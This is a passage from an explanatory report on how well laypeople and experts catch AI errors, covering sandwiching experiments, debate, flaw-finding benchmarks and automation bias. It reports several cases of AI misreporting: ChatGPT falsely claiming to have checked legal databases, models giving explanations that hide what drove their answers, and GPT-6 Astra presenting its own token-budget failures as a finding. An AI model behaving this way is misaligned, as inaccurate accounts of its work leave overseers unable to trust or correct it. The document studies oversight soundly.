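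An overseer can also learn about the system itself, as the EU AI Act expects, and some of this knowledge can let them catch an error even if they have no expertise in the subject.

How far to trust a system depends partly on what it had access to. In 2023 a court fined two American lawyers for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Someone who knew this could have dismissed the assurance without knowing any law. Many current systems can search databases, so an overseer now has to find out whether the system actually did so, preferably from a log that the software keeps automatically.

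The lawyers' case also shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be false. An account can also mislead by leaving out what influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. An overseer can check each step of a model's stated reasoning as an argument, but should not assume that it describes what produced the answer.

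Human experts' tone and confidence give listeners some idea of whether to trust them, and AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. It suggests that researchers might find them with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. If they do, an overseer might be able to spot an untrustworthy answer even when its wording gives no sign of a problem.

#### Learning where a model fails

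Overseers should also learn how models typically fail. In June 2026 Collins and Thorne's group published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models, which it traces to one main cause, the sources of the models' information. Three are failures of reflexivity, which in this group's work concerns people's habit of assessing their own expertise before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The classification includes an example of each kind, which could help an overseer recognise a failure but not predict how often it will occur or on which questions.

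People adjust their use of a system when they see it fail. Anthis and colleagues had 577 people use an AI system that generated diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output, on either easier or harder tasks. Participants used the system less when they saw more errors. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. The participants may have sensibly avoided judging the system as they would judge a person, or they may have reacted to the number of errors and paid little attention to where they occurred, which an overseer needs to notice.

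*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether it helps to teach people where a model tends to fail. Earlier researchers had used software to find groups of questions on which a model was likely to fail, and had taught users to recognise them, with disappointing results. To check whether such groups exist, Stringham and colleagues sorted the questions in two datasets by their existing labels, and found sizeable groups on which the model was error-prone. In a user study, teaching people these patterns helped them anticipate the model's errors, but did not have the same positive effect on the combined accuracy of people and model.

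The two results are compatible. A user who knows that a model often fails on a topic still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time on two-choice questions about drug interactions, a user who always picks the other answer will be right only 40% of the time. Knowing where the model often fails helps if people can use it to decide where to focus their effort.

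Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Of these answers, 200 are about drug interactions, and 120 of those are right. The other 800 include 780 right answers. The overseer introduced earlier, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, can check everything or only the drug interactions:

| What the overseer checks | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after oversight |
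|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| All 1,000 answers | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Only the 200 on drug interactions | 48 | 12 | 936 |

The overseer is no better at pharmacology in the third row than in the second, but does much more good. However, this leaves 20 wrong answers on other topics unchecked, which may be unacceptable if any of them could kill someone.

Someone still has to find the pattern in the model's mistakes, and Stringham and colleagues conclude that automated methods for doing so need to improve. A pharmacologist could instead mark a sample of answers and record where the mistakes cluster. Overseers without that training could then use the record until a new version of the model fails in different places.

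## How well people outside a field catch model errors

An overseer who knows no pharmacology can still question a model about its answer, search the web, or ask a second model for objections. To measure how much this helps, researchers need questions that the overseer cannot answer but an expert can. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this, which she called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the overseer's and the expert's.

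### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-specialists know less than the model about some subject and specialists know more. The non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists or from anything specialists have written. When the non-specialists think they have succeeded, the specialists mark the results. Julian Michael, who studies debate between models, explains the purpose in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a method raises non-specialists to the level of specialists, that is some evidence that specialists could use it to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

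*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the design with medical advice. People without medical training try to make a model give only sound advice, and they are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. But a model trained on thousands of web pages with the same outdated advice may repeat it consistently. The non-specialists also have to decide when the advice is good enough, because in real use no specialist would check it afterwards.

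The design works only while specialists know more than the model, so researchers have to keep finding harder tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software planning. A user who can't fully specify or check what they want works with a model on a requirements document, and an expert judges how closely the document matches the user's intention.

### The first experiment

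Bowman and colleagues carried out the first test of Cotra's proposal, using two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered each set. They could chat freely with a language model and reset the conversation so that the model's earlier answers would not influence its new ones.

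| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the deference baseline by about 10 percentage points, even when that baseline used the best prompting method, which is a large gain for an unstructured chat. The expert figures are less reliable, because the MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the "experts" on QuALITY were people who had time to read the story.

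The table leaves out one participant from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and the design requires people who know less than the model. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody can do for a real overseer.

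Access to the model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. Answers that the weighted vote rated at 99% confidence, the maximum, were right only 81% of the time. An organisation that accepted such answers without further checks would have been wrong about one time in five.

### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined the transcripts of these conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result, that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise took the model's word. Participants who reached the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

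A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. With four choices, their accuracy alone is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Setting this equal to 57.2% gives *k* ≈ 0.43. Now suppose the participant accepts the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too. Their accuracy becomes

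0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756,

or 75.6%, and the participants actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people and models probably find some of the same questions hard. But it shows that people could have achieved the whole gain without finding a single flaw in an answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves.

This strategy stops working as models improve, because people are sometimes wrong when they think they know something, and a good enough model will be right more often than they are.

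The transcripts don't show that questioning the model was useless, because people presumably send more messages when a question is hard, and they would get more of those questions wrong anyway. On QuALITY, where nobody could know the answers in advance, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, so much of the gain on QuALITY may well have come from real checking, though of a kind that any careful reader could do.

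### Questioning a model about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants would rarely be able to answer. In the first, 192 people in the UK, recruited through the research website Prolific, each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 but could not search the web, and spent about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

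The researchers had hoped to exclude people with professional experience in medicine or law, but too few of the people they screened took part, so they opened the study to others. Most participants were presumably laypeople. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting its direct answers.

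| Model's direct answer | Number of cases | Participants right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 38% |

These figures give a hit rate of 38% and a false alarm rate of about 18%. By the earlier arithmetic, beating deference would have required a false alarm rate below 12.5%.

Even the 38% figure overstates how well participants caught the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participant only had to agree. Another 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions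 would work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

Participants also gave a probability for each answer, which the researchers converted to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The log-odds they gave the model's answer rose by an average of 1.51 when that answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. With these changes, someone who began at 50% would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one. People therefore had some sense of when the model was wrong, but still usually moved towards its answer.

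#### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned test. Where the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate (*p* < 0.001). That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

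Seeing both arguments made people trust the model less. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to about 75% confidence in the model's answer after seeing them, or 83% without them. This caution helps when the model is wrong, but this model was usually right, and people who saw the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

### Adding online research

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues looked for more committed participants and gave them more time. They hired 106 UK freelancers through Upwork, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $840. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

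Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Both groups changed slightly more of the model's right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The research questions didn't significantly change accuracy even on the 12 questions that the model got wrong. Specialists who looked at those 12 thought that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

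Some checks were simple. One question depended on whether a Lojban translation of "cry" should use *klaku* or *krixa*, and a dictionary shows that *krixa* means to cry out or yell. Legal questions were harder to look up. One participant found relevant law but applied it wrongly, deciding that a piece of evidence was admissible because it seemed to fit several exceptions to the hearsay rule.

#### Confidence after a search

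Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and still more confident after searching the web. Their confidence rose whether the answer was right or wrong, though less when it was wrong. In a later version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues quote a participant who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

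How much an empty search should reassure someone depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a layperson's search would reveal a contradiction for one wrong answer in five, and never for a right one. After finding nothing, the layperson should believe the answer with probability

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79.

If a specialist's search would expose four wrong answers in five, finding nothing should raise the specialist's confidence to

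0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

The layperson's confidence should barely move from 75%. Averaged over many wrong answers, it should fall to about 63% in this example (0.8 × 0.79), because the occasional contradiction brings it to zero. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. There were only 12 wrong answers, so a few misleading web pages may explain part of the rise.

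#### Searching without the model

Ten more people answered the same 48 questions by searching the web without seeing the model's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had the model's help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

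The comparison still suggests that participants combined the two sources badly. If the model and a web search fail on different questions, a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Someone who reads the model's answer first may never notice the disagreement. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

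Among everyone in this second study, including these ten, 16 people reported professional experience in medicine, 10 in law and 3 in learning an invented language, with relevant university study counted as experience. None of these kinds of experience predicted how well people did, but the analysis looked at each one across all 48 questions, and only 12 were about surgery. A nurse who did better than others on only those 12 might not have stood out.

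### Scientists outside their field

A 2023 study by David Rein and colleagues gives a better idea of what capable people can find out by reading. It introduced GPQA, a set of very difficult four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. People with similar training in other fields scored 34%. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

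Guessing would have scored 25%. After the same correction for guessing as before, the non-experts knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. These non-experts had a scientific education and were used to reading difficult papers, so a lack of general ability does not explain the gap.

The researchers wanted questions that people could not answer by searching, and paid question writers extra when experts succeeded and non-experts failed, so the gap between the two groups is partly a product of the design. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had less scientific training but did much better with web searches on law and surgery questions adapted from study guides. Reading seems to help outsiders much more when someone has written the answer down in a form they can find and apply.

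GPQA also tested people on producing answers, and they might have done better at judging a finished one. Half an hour of searching takes far less effort than the long study of a literature that gives someone primary source knowledge. The results show that quick reading is a poor substitute for expertise, but they are little evidence of how well a persistent reader would do. Models have since passed the experts' scores, so these questions no longer sandwich the best models between non-experts and experts.

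### How a second model could supply the missing knowledge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If that is right, a judge from outside the field can learn what matters from the debaters. For example, if an answer about painkillers omits the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, an opposing model has a reason to point it out. The judge then only has to decide whether the danger is real, which they can check in a reference book.

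It is less clear that debate could replace knowledge of whom to trust. If one model cited Weber's 1996 paper and its opponent truthfully objected that physicists ignored it, the first could reply, also truthfully, that no physicist had refuted it. The judge would need to know what the physicists' silence meant, and without that knowledge might prefer the debater who explained it more persuasively.

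Judges have a different task when they work with AI-written critiques. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe "rater assistance", in which an AI assistant points out flaws in an output or automates part of the rating. The person may not hear a defence of the output, and then has to recognise false criticisms without help. Bridgers and colleagues also propose combining ratings that people and AI systems make separately, for example by relying on whichever is more confident in each case. The person then needs to judge some of the cases well, and the organisation needs to know which ones.

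Early results with model-written critiques were promising. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested critiques of computer code. Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Judging the summaries required little specialist knowledge, and the contractors were programmers, so neither experiment shows that critiques can help someone judge work in a field they do not know. The research questions in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment were a weaker form of this help, and they did not improve laypeople's accuracy.

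### Human judges of debates

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores about 50%. Recchia and colleagues used "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it chooses. Always believing the adviser is a much better strategy in that setup, which makes it harder to beat.

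#### Debates about hidden stories

The first experiments used stories from the QuALITY dataset that judges could not read in full. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates of one or two turns did not help judges. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had experienced human debaters argue using verified quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

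The "expert" in these experiments was someone who had read a short story, which takes less than an hour. The judges lacked information but had the skills to understand it, and they could rely on the verified quotations. A debate about treating heart disease may depend on background knowledge that no quotation supplies.

#### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that scientists had checked against research. They recruited 68 judges through Prolific, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. GPT-4o used reference sources to argue both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancy sessions, and the judges could ask questions.

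| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The consultancy average combines two opposite effects. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right, but fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong. The final figures are close to the 82% and 38% in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, although the questions, models and instructions all differed. In both experiments, laypeople with one persuasive source answered most questions wrongly when that source was wrong.

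In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptical judges) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate.

#### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged one case about one of ten scientific or technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

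Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which was not a significant change. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused the judges into guessing. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being correct before the debate and 53 after it, and with so few judges, 53 is not clearly better than chance.

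Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk to each other. The accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate, and discussion among the judges brought no further gain. Voting also raised accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. An organisation without a specialist might therefore do better to poll several laypeople separately than to rely on one layperson, provided they don't all share the same misconception.

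Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and specialists did not verify them. Some of the missing knowledge was also simple. One debate concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only explored the idea. People who remember Concorde already know some of the background, and others could soon learn it with a search engine.

### Whether the benefit depends on what the judge knows

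Judges who were unsure at the start seem to gain the most from debate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with low initial confidence reached 76.7% accuracy with debate and 56.4% with consultancy. Among very confident judges, the figures were 70.7% and 63.4%. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was only about four points and not statistically significant.

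Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, however. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical judges had very different beliefs about COVID-19 but began with almost the same accuracy on the specific claims. Neither study tested judges' general knowledge of the subject or compared laypeople with specialists judging the same debates. The results suggest that debate helps people who have not made up their minds, but they can't show how much background a judge needs to follow a technical argument.

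Beating consultancy is also easier than beating deference, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real developer would not choose such an adviser. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. The studies by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues don't make that comparison.

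### The missing middle

None of these studies placed its participants on Collins and Evans's ladder of expertise, but how the researchers recruited them gives a rough idea of where they belong.

| Study | Who judged or answered | Likely place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Data-labelling workers | Popular understanding or less on most specialist MMLU questions; QuALITY needed no specialism |
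| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Prolific users of any background | Mostly popular understanding or less |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Freelancers, a few with medical or legal experience | Mostly popular understanding plus quick reading |
| GPQA | Scientists from other fields, compared with specialists | Contributory expertise elsewhere plus quick reading, compared with contributory expertise |
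| OpenAI's critique studies | Readers of summaries; programmers checking code | No specialism needed; contributory expertise |
| Story debates | People who had not read the story in full | No specialism needed |
| Rahman and colleagues | Prolific users with mainstream or sceptical views | Popular understanding |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific users without expertise in the subjects | Popular understanding or less |

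Researchers have compared laypeople with practitioners, but no study recruited interactional experts, who fall between the two, or measured interactional expertise. A few of the freelancers with medical or legal experience might have qualified as interactional experts, but nobody asked how long they had spent talking with practitioners. The non-experts in GPQA most resemble the two physicists from other specialties in Collins's marking test.

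These results therefore neither support nor refute the claim that interactional expertise is enough for some kinds of oversight. A direct test would be to give the same flawed answers to laypeople, cardiologists, and medical journalists or hospital administrators who have had years of close contact with cardiologists. If Collins and Evans are right, the journalists and administrators should be nearly as good as the cardiologists at noticing that an answer relies on a study nobody takes seriously. They might be no better than the laypeople at finding a mistake in a calculation.

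The usual questions would be a poor test of whether interactional expertise helps people catch model errors. Researchers need an answer key, so they choose questions with settled answers and ask people to pick between two or four options. An outsider can often look up a settled answer, and a list of options leaves little room for omissions or poor judgement about which evidence matters. Interactional expertise should help most with those errors, so a study that used these questions could miss its value even if it recruited the right people.

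## How well practitioners catch model errors

Practitioners have the training that the laypeople in those experiments lacked. That training lets them find nearly all of a model's mistakes in some fields, but in others they miss more than half.

### Experts marking flawed answers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains right and wrong answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the grammar of Lojban, with detailed notes on the errors. For 113 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, language models wrote arguments for both the right and the wrong answer. At least two experts then marked every sentence that seemed false, misleading or illogical. Six American lawyers reviewed the legal arguments, three for contract law and three for evidence law.

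Pairs of programmers judged solutions to competition problems, and if they thought a program was faulty, they had to supply an input on which it failed. Scientists, most of whom had a doctorate in the relevant field, reviewed false solutions to problems in physics, chemistry and biology. They usually edited these solutions to make the errors harder for a non-expert with a search engine to find.

The medical questions came from American licensing exams. The researchers chose 319 so that GPT-4 had answered four-fifths of them wrongly. Two clinicians evaluated each of GPT-4's answers. They could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

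Recchia and colleagues then estimated how well a single expert or small panel does against the agreed labels. Their figures translate into hit rates and false alarm rates:

| Material | Judged by | Flawed items found | Sound items rejected | Flaw correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | Programmers | 98% | 1% | not measured |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% | 85% |
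| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Sentences about law | One lawyer | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Answers to hard medical questions | One clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |

Laypeople who questioned GPT-3.5 about similar subjects reached the right answer in 38% of the cases where the model was wrong, and abandoned about 18% of its right answers. The experts on law, Lojban and surgery did far better on both measures, but they were judging single sentences, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

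The differences between fields are partly due to how the researchers chose the material. They excluded the 18% of sentences on law, surgery and Lojban that the experts disagreed about, which makes experts in those fields look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work. The medical questions were unusually hard. Programmers had an advantage because a failed test proves there is an error.

The last column of the table shows that experts sometimes reject an answer for the wrong reason. The lawyer marked 82% of the flawed sentences but described the agreed flaw in only 59%. Claude judged whether two descriptions matched, so some mismatches may only reflect different wording. An overseer can accept or reject an answer correctly by luck, but needs to know what is wrong with it to fix it.

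Programmers found it especially hard to describe the flaws in reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4 explain whether a program worked, and picked out explanations that gave the right verdict but misidentified the bug or made some other mistake. Programmers' descriptions of the flaw matched the reference description in only 26% of these cases. An overseer who knows the conclusion is correct has less reason to examine how the model reached it.

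#### Where models did better than the experts

Recchia and colleagues gave the same tasks to five models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the medical questions, nearly all of them were better than the clinician at telling flawed answers from sound ones and at describing the flaw. The researchers acknowledge that a panel of clinicians might have done better. The models described flaws in the surgery answers about as well as the surgery panel did, and the best model was about as good as the programmers on short programs.

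Lojban was the exception, with every model performing well below the human expert. Few people write in Lojban, so the models' training data presumably contained little of it. All five models are now old, so the gap may have closed.

### Work without an answer key

For much professional work, the only available standard is what good practitioners would accept. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used its own staff's standard to test whether models could do its work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

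Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

An earlier round provides more detail about individual mistakes. It covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Fable 5.1 that contained too much information to communicate anything clearly, even though the model had seen many examples of Epoch's style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

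Epoch did not ask outsiders to grade the same work, so we can only guess which faults a fluent non-practitioner would have seen. Almost anyone shown the cluttered chart beside the designer's clean one would notice the difference. Someone with interactional expertise, such as a journalist who has spent years talking to AI researchers, seems well placed to spot reused ideas and badly chosen findings, because doing so requires knowing what people in the field have already tried and what they would find surprising.

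A model's reliance on first attempts is harder to see. The finished article may not show it, so the overseer has to look at the record of the work and know how many attempts a careful researcher would have made. Practitioners have the advantage because they know what the work is like.

The token budget is an intermediate case. A report that 22% of runs failed looks ordinary, and a reader who has never run such an experiment may believe it. But researchers complain to each other about runs that hit the token limit, so someone who had spent enough time with them might ask what the limit was, much as Collins asked Barry Barish whether the LIGO prototype had used power recycling. Finding out the token limit would then require a practitioner, or at least access to the settings.

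#### Choosing between research proposals

Epoch could write down what it expects from a chart or an article. The qualities of a good research idea are harder to specify, and experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four to a proposal. The four scored it alone, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

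Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

For the most part, these practitioners agreed with each other no more often than chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, but the judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards matched other people's noticeably more often. This last result comes from only 65 comparisons, so the measured agreement could easily be several points too high or too low.

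To build the benchmark, the researchers kept pairs where someone was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, narrowly better than chance, and the other models' results were within the range expected from chance. Fable 5 matched 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

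These models predicted the experts' preferences poorly, but the result is weaker evidence about who has better judgement. The 77% applies to pairs selected because someone found the choice clear, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research. Some of the models' errors also came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

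*InsightPro* (2026) found that a model could match experts' opinions of research ideas much more closely. Three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty and importance. On average, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts'.

If scores follow a normal distribution, two people whose scores have a correlation of *r* will put a random pair of ideas in the same order with probability

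1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For *r* = 0.57 this is about 69%, well above the safety researchers' 53% before discussion. One possible reason is that the 72 ideas came from six different systems, so they may have varied more in quality than proposals written by a single system.

Soundness was the only quality in *InsightPro* on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. It was also the quality on which the experts agreed least. This is awkward for oversight, because an overseer usually most needs to know whether an idea would work. If an organisation asks one practitioner to approve or reject a research plan, the decision may depend heavily on which practitioner it asks.

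### Automation bias

A practitioner who could have found an error alone may still accept it when a machine makes it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, often with pilots. In a flight-simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots followed false automated warnings, and some later remembered nonexistent evidence that supported the warnings.

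Deferring to an accurate system is sensible. It becomes a bias when people defer more than the system's record and the available evidence justify. The clinician in FindTheFlaws may have shown this bias. Only 62 of the 222 medical answers in the comparison were right, so rejecting every answer would have been correct 72% of the time. The clinician was correct on only 58%, and most of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

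The clinicians did not know at first that the researchers had picked questions that were difficult for the model. Before the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% right. After that, the one clinician who answered every question agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The nine other clinicians, who shared the questions between them, did not change noticeably. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, so a difference between the earlier and later questions could also explain the change.

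#### Radiologists given wrong advice

The clearest comparison of radiologists by experience comes from mammography. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

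| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong category for over half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. There were only five of them, so their average is uncertain. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were also different from those with right ones, so harder images could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

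The deference baseline makes the benefit of experience look smaller. Accepting every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been correct 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would have been correct on

0.7 × 82.3% + 0.3 × 45.5% ≈ 71%

of them, the moderately experienced on 64% and the inexperienced on 62%. Fifteen years of practice made the radiologists about as accurate as a system that was wrong nearly a third of the time.

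In a larger study in 2024, Feiyang Yu, Alex Moehring and colleagues analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI assistance. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the assistance helped or harmed a radiologist. The two results are compatible, because experience could protect people from obviously wrong advice without making much difference to their overall performance.

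#### Other specialties

Faulty AI advice can mislead dermatologists too. In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 people with different amounts of training to diagnose skin lesions from images. Good AI support raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced gained the most. When the researchers made the system favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled people at every level of experience, including experts.

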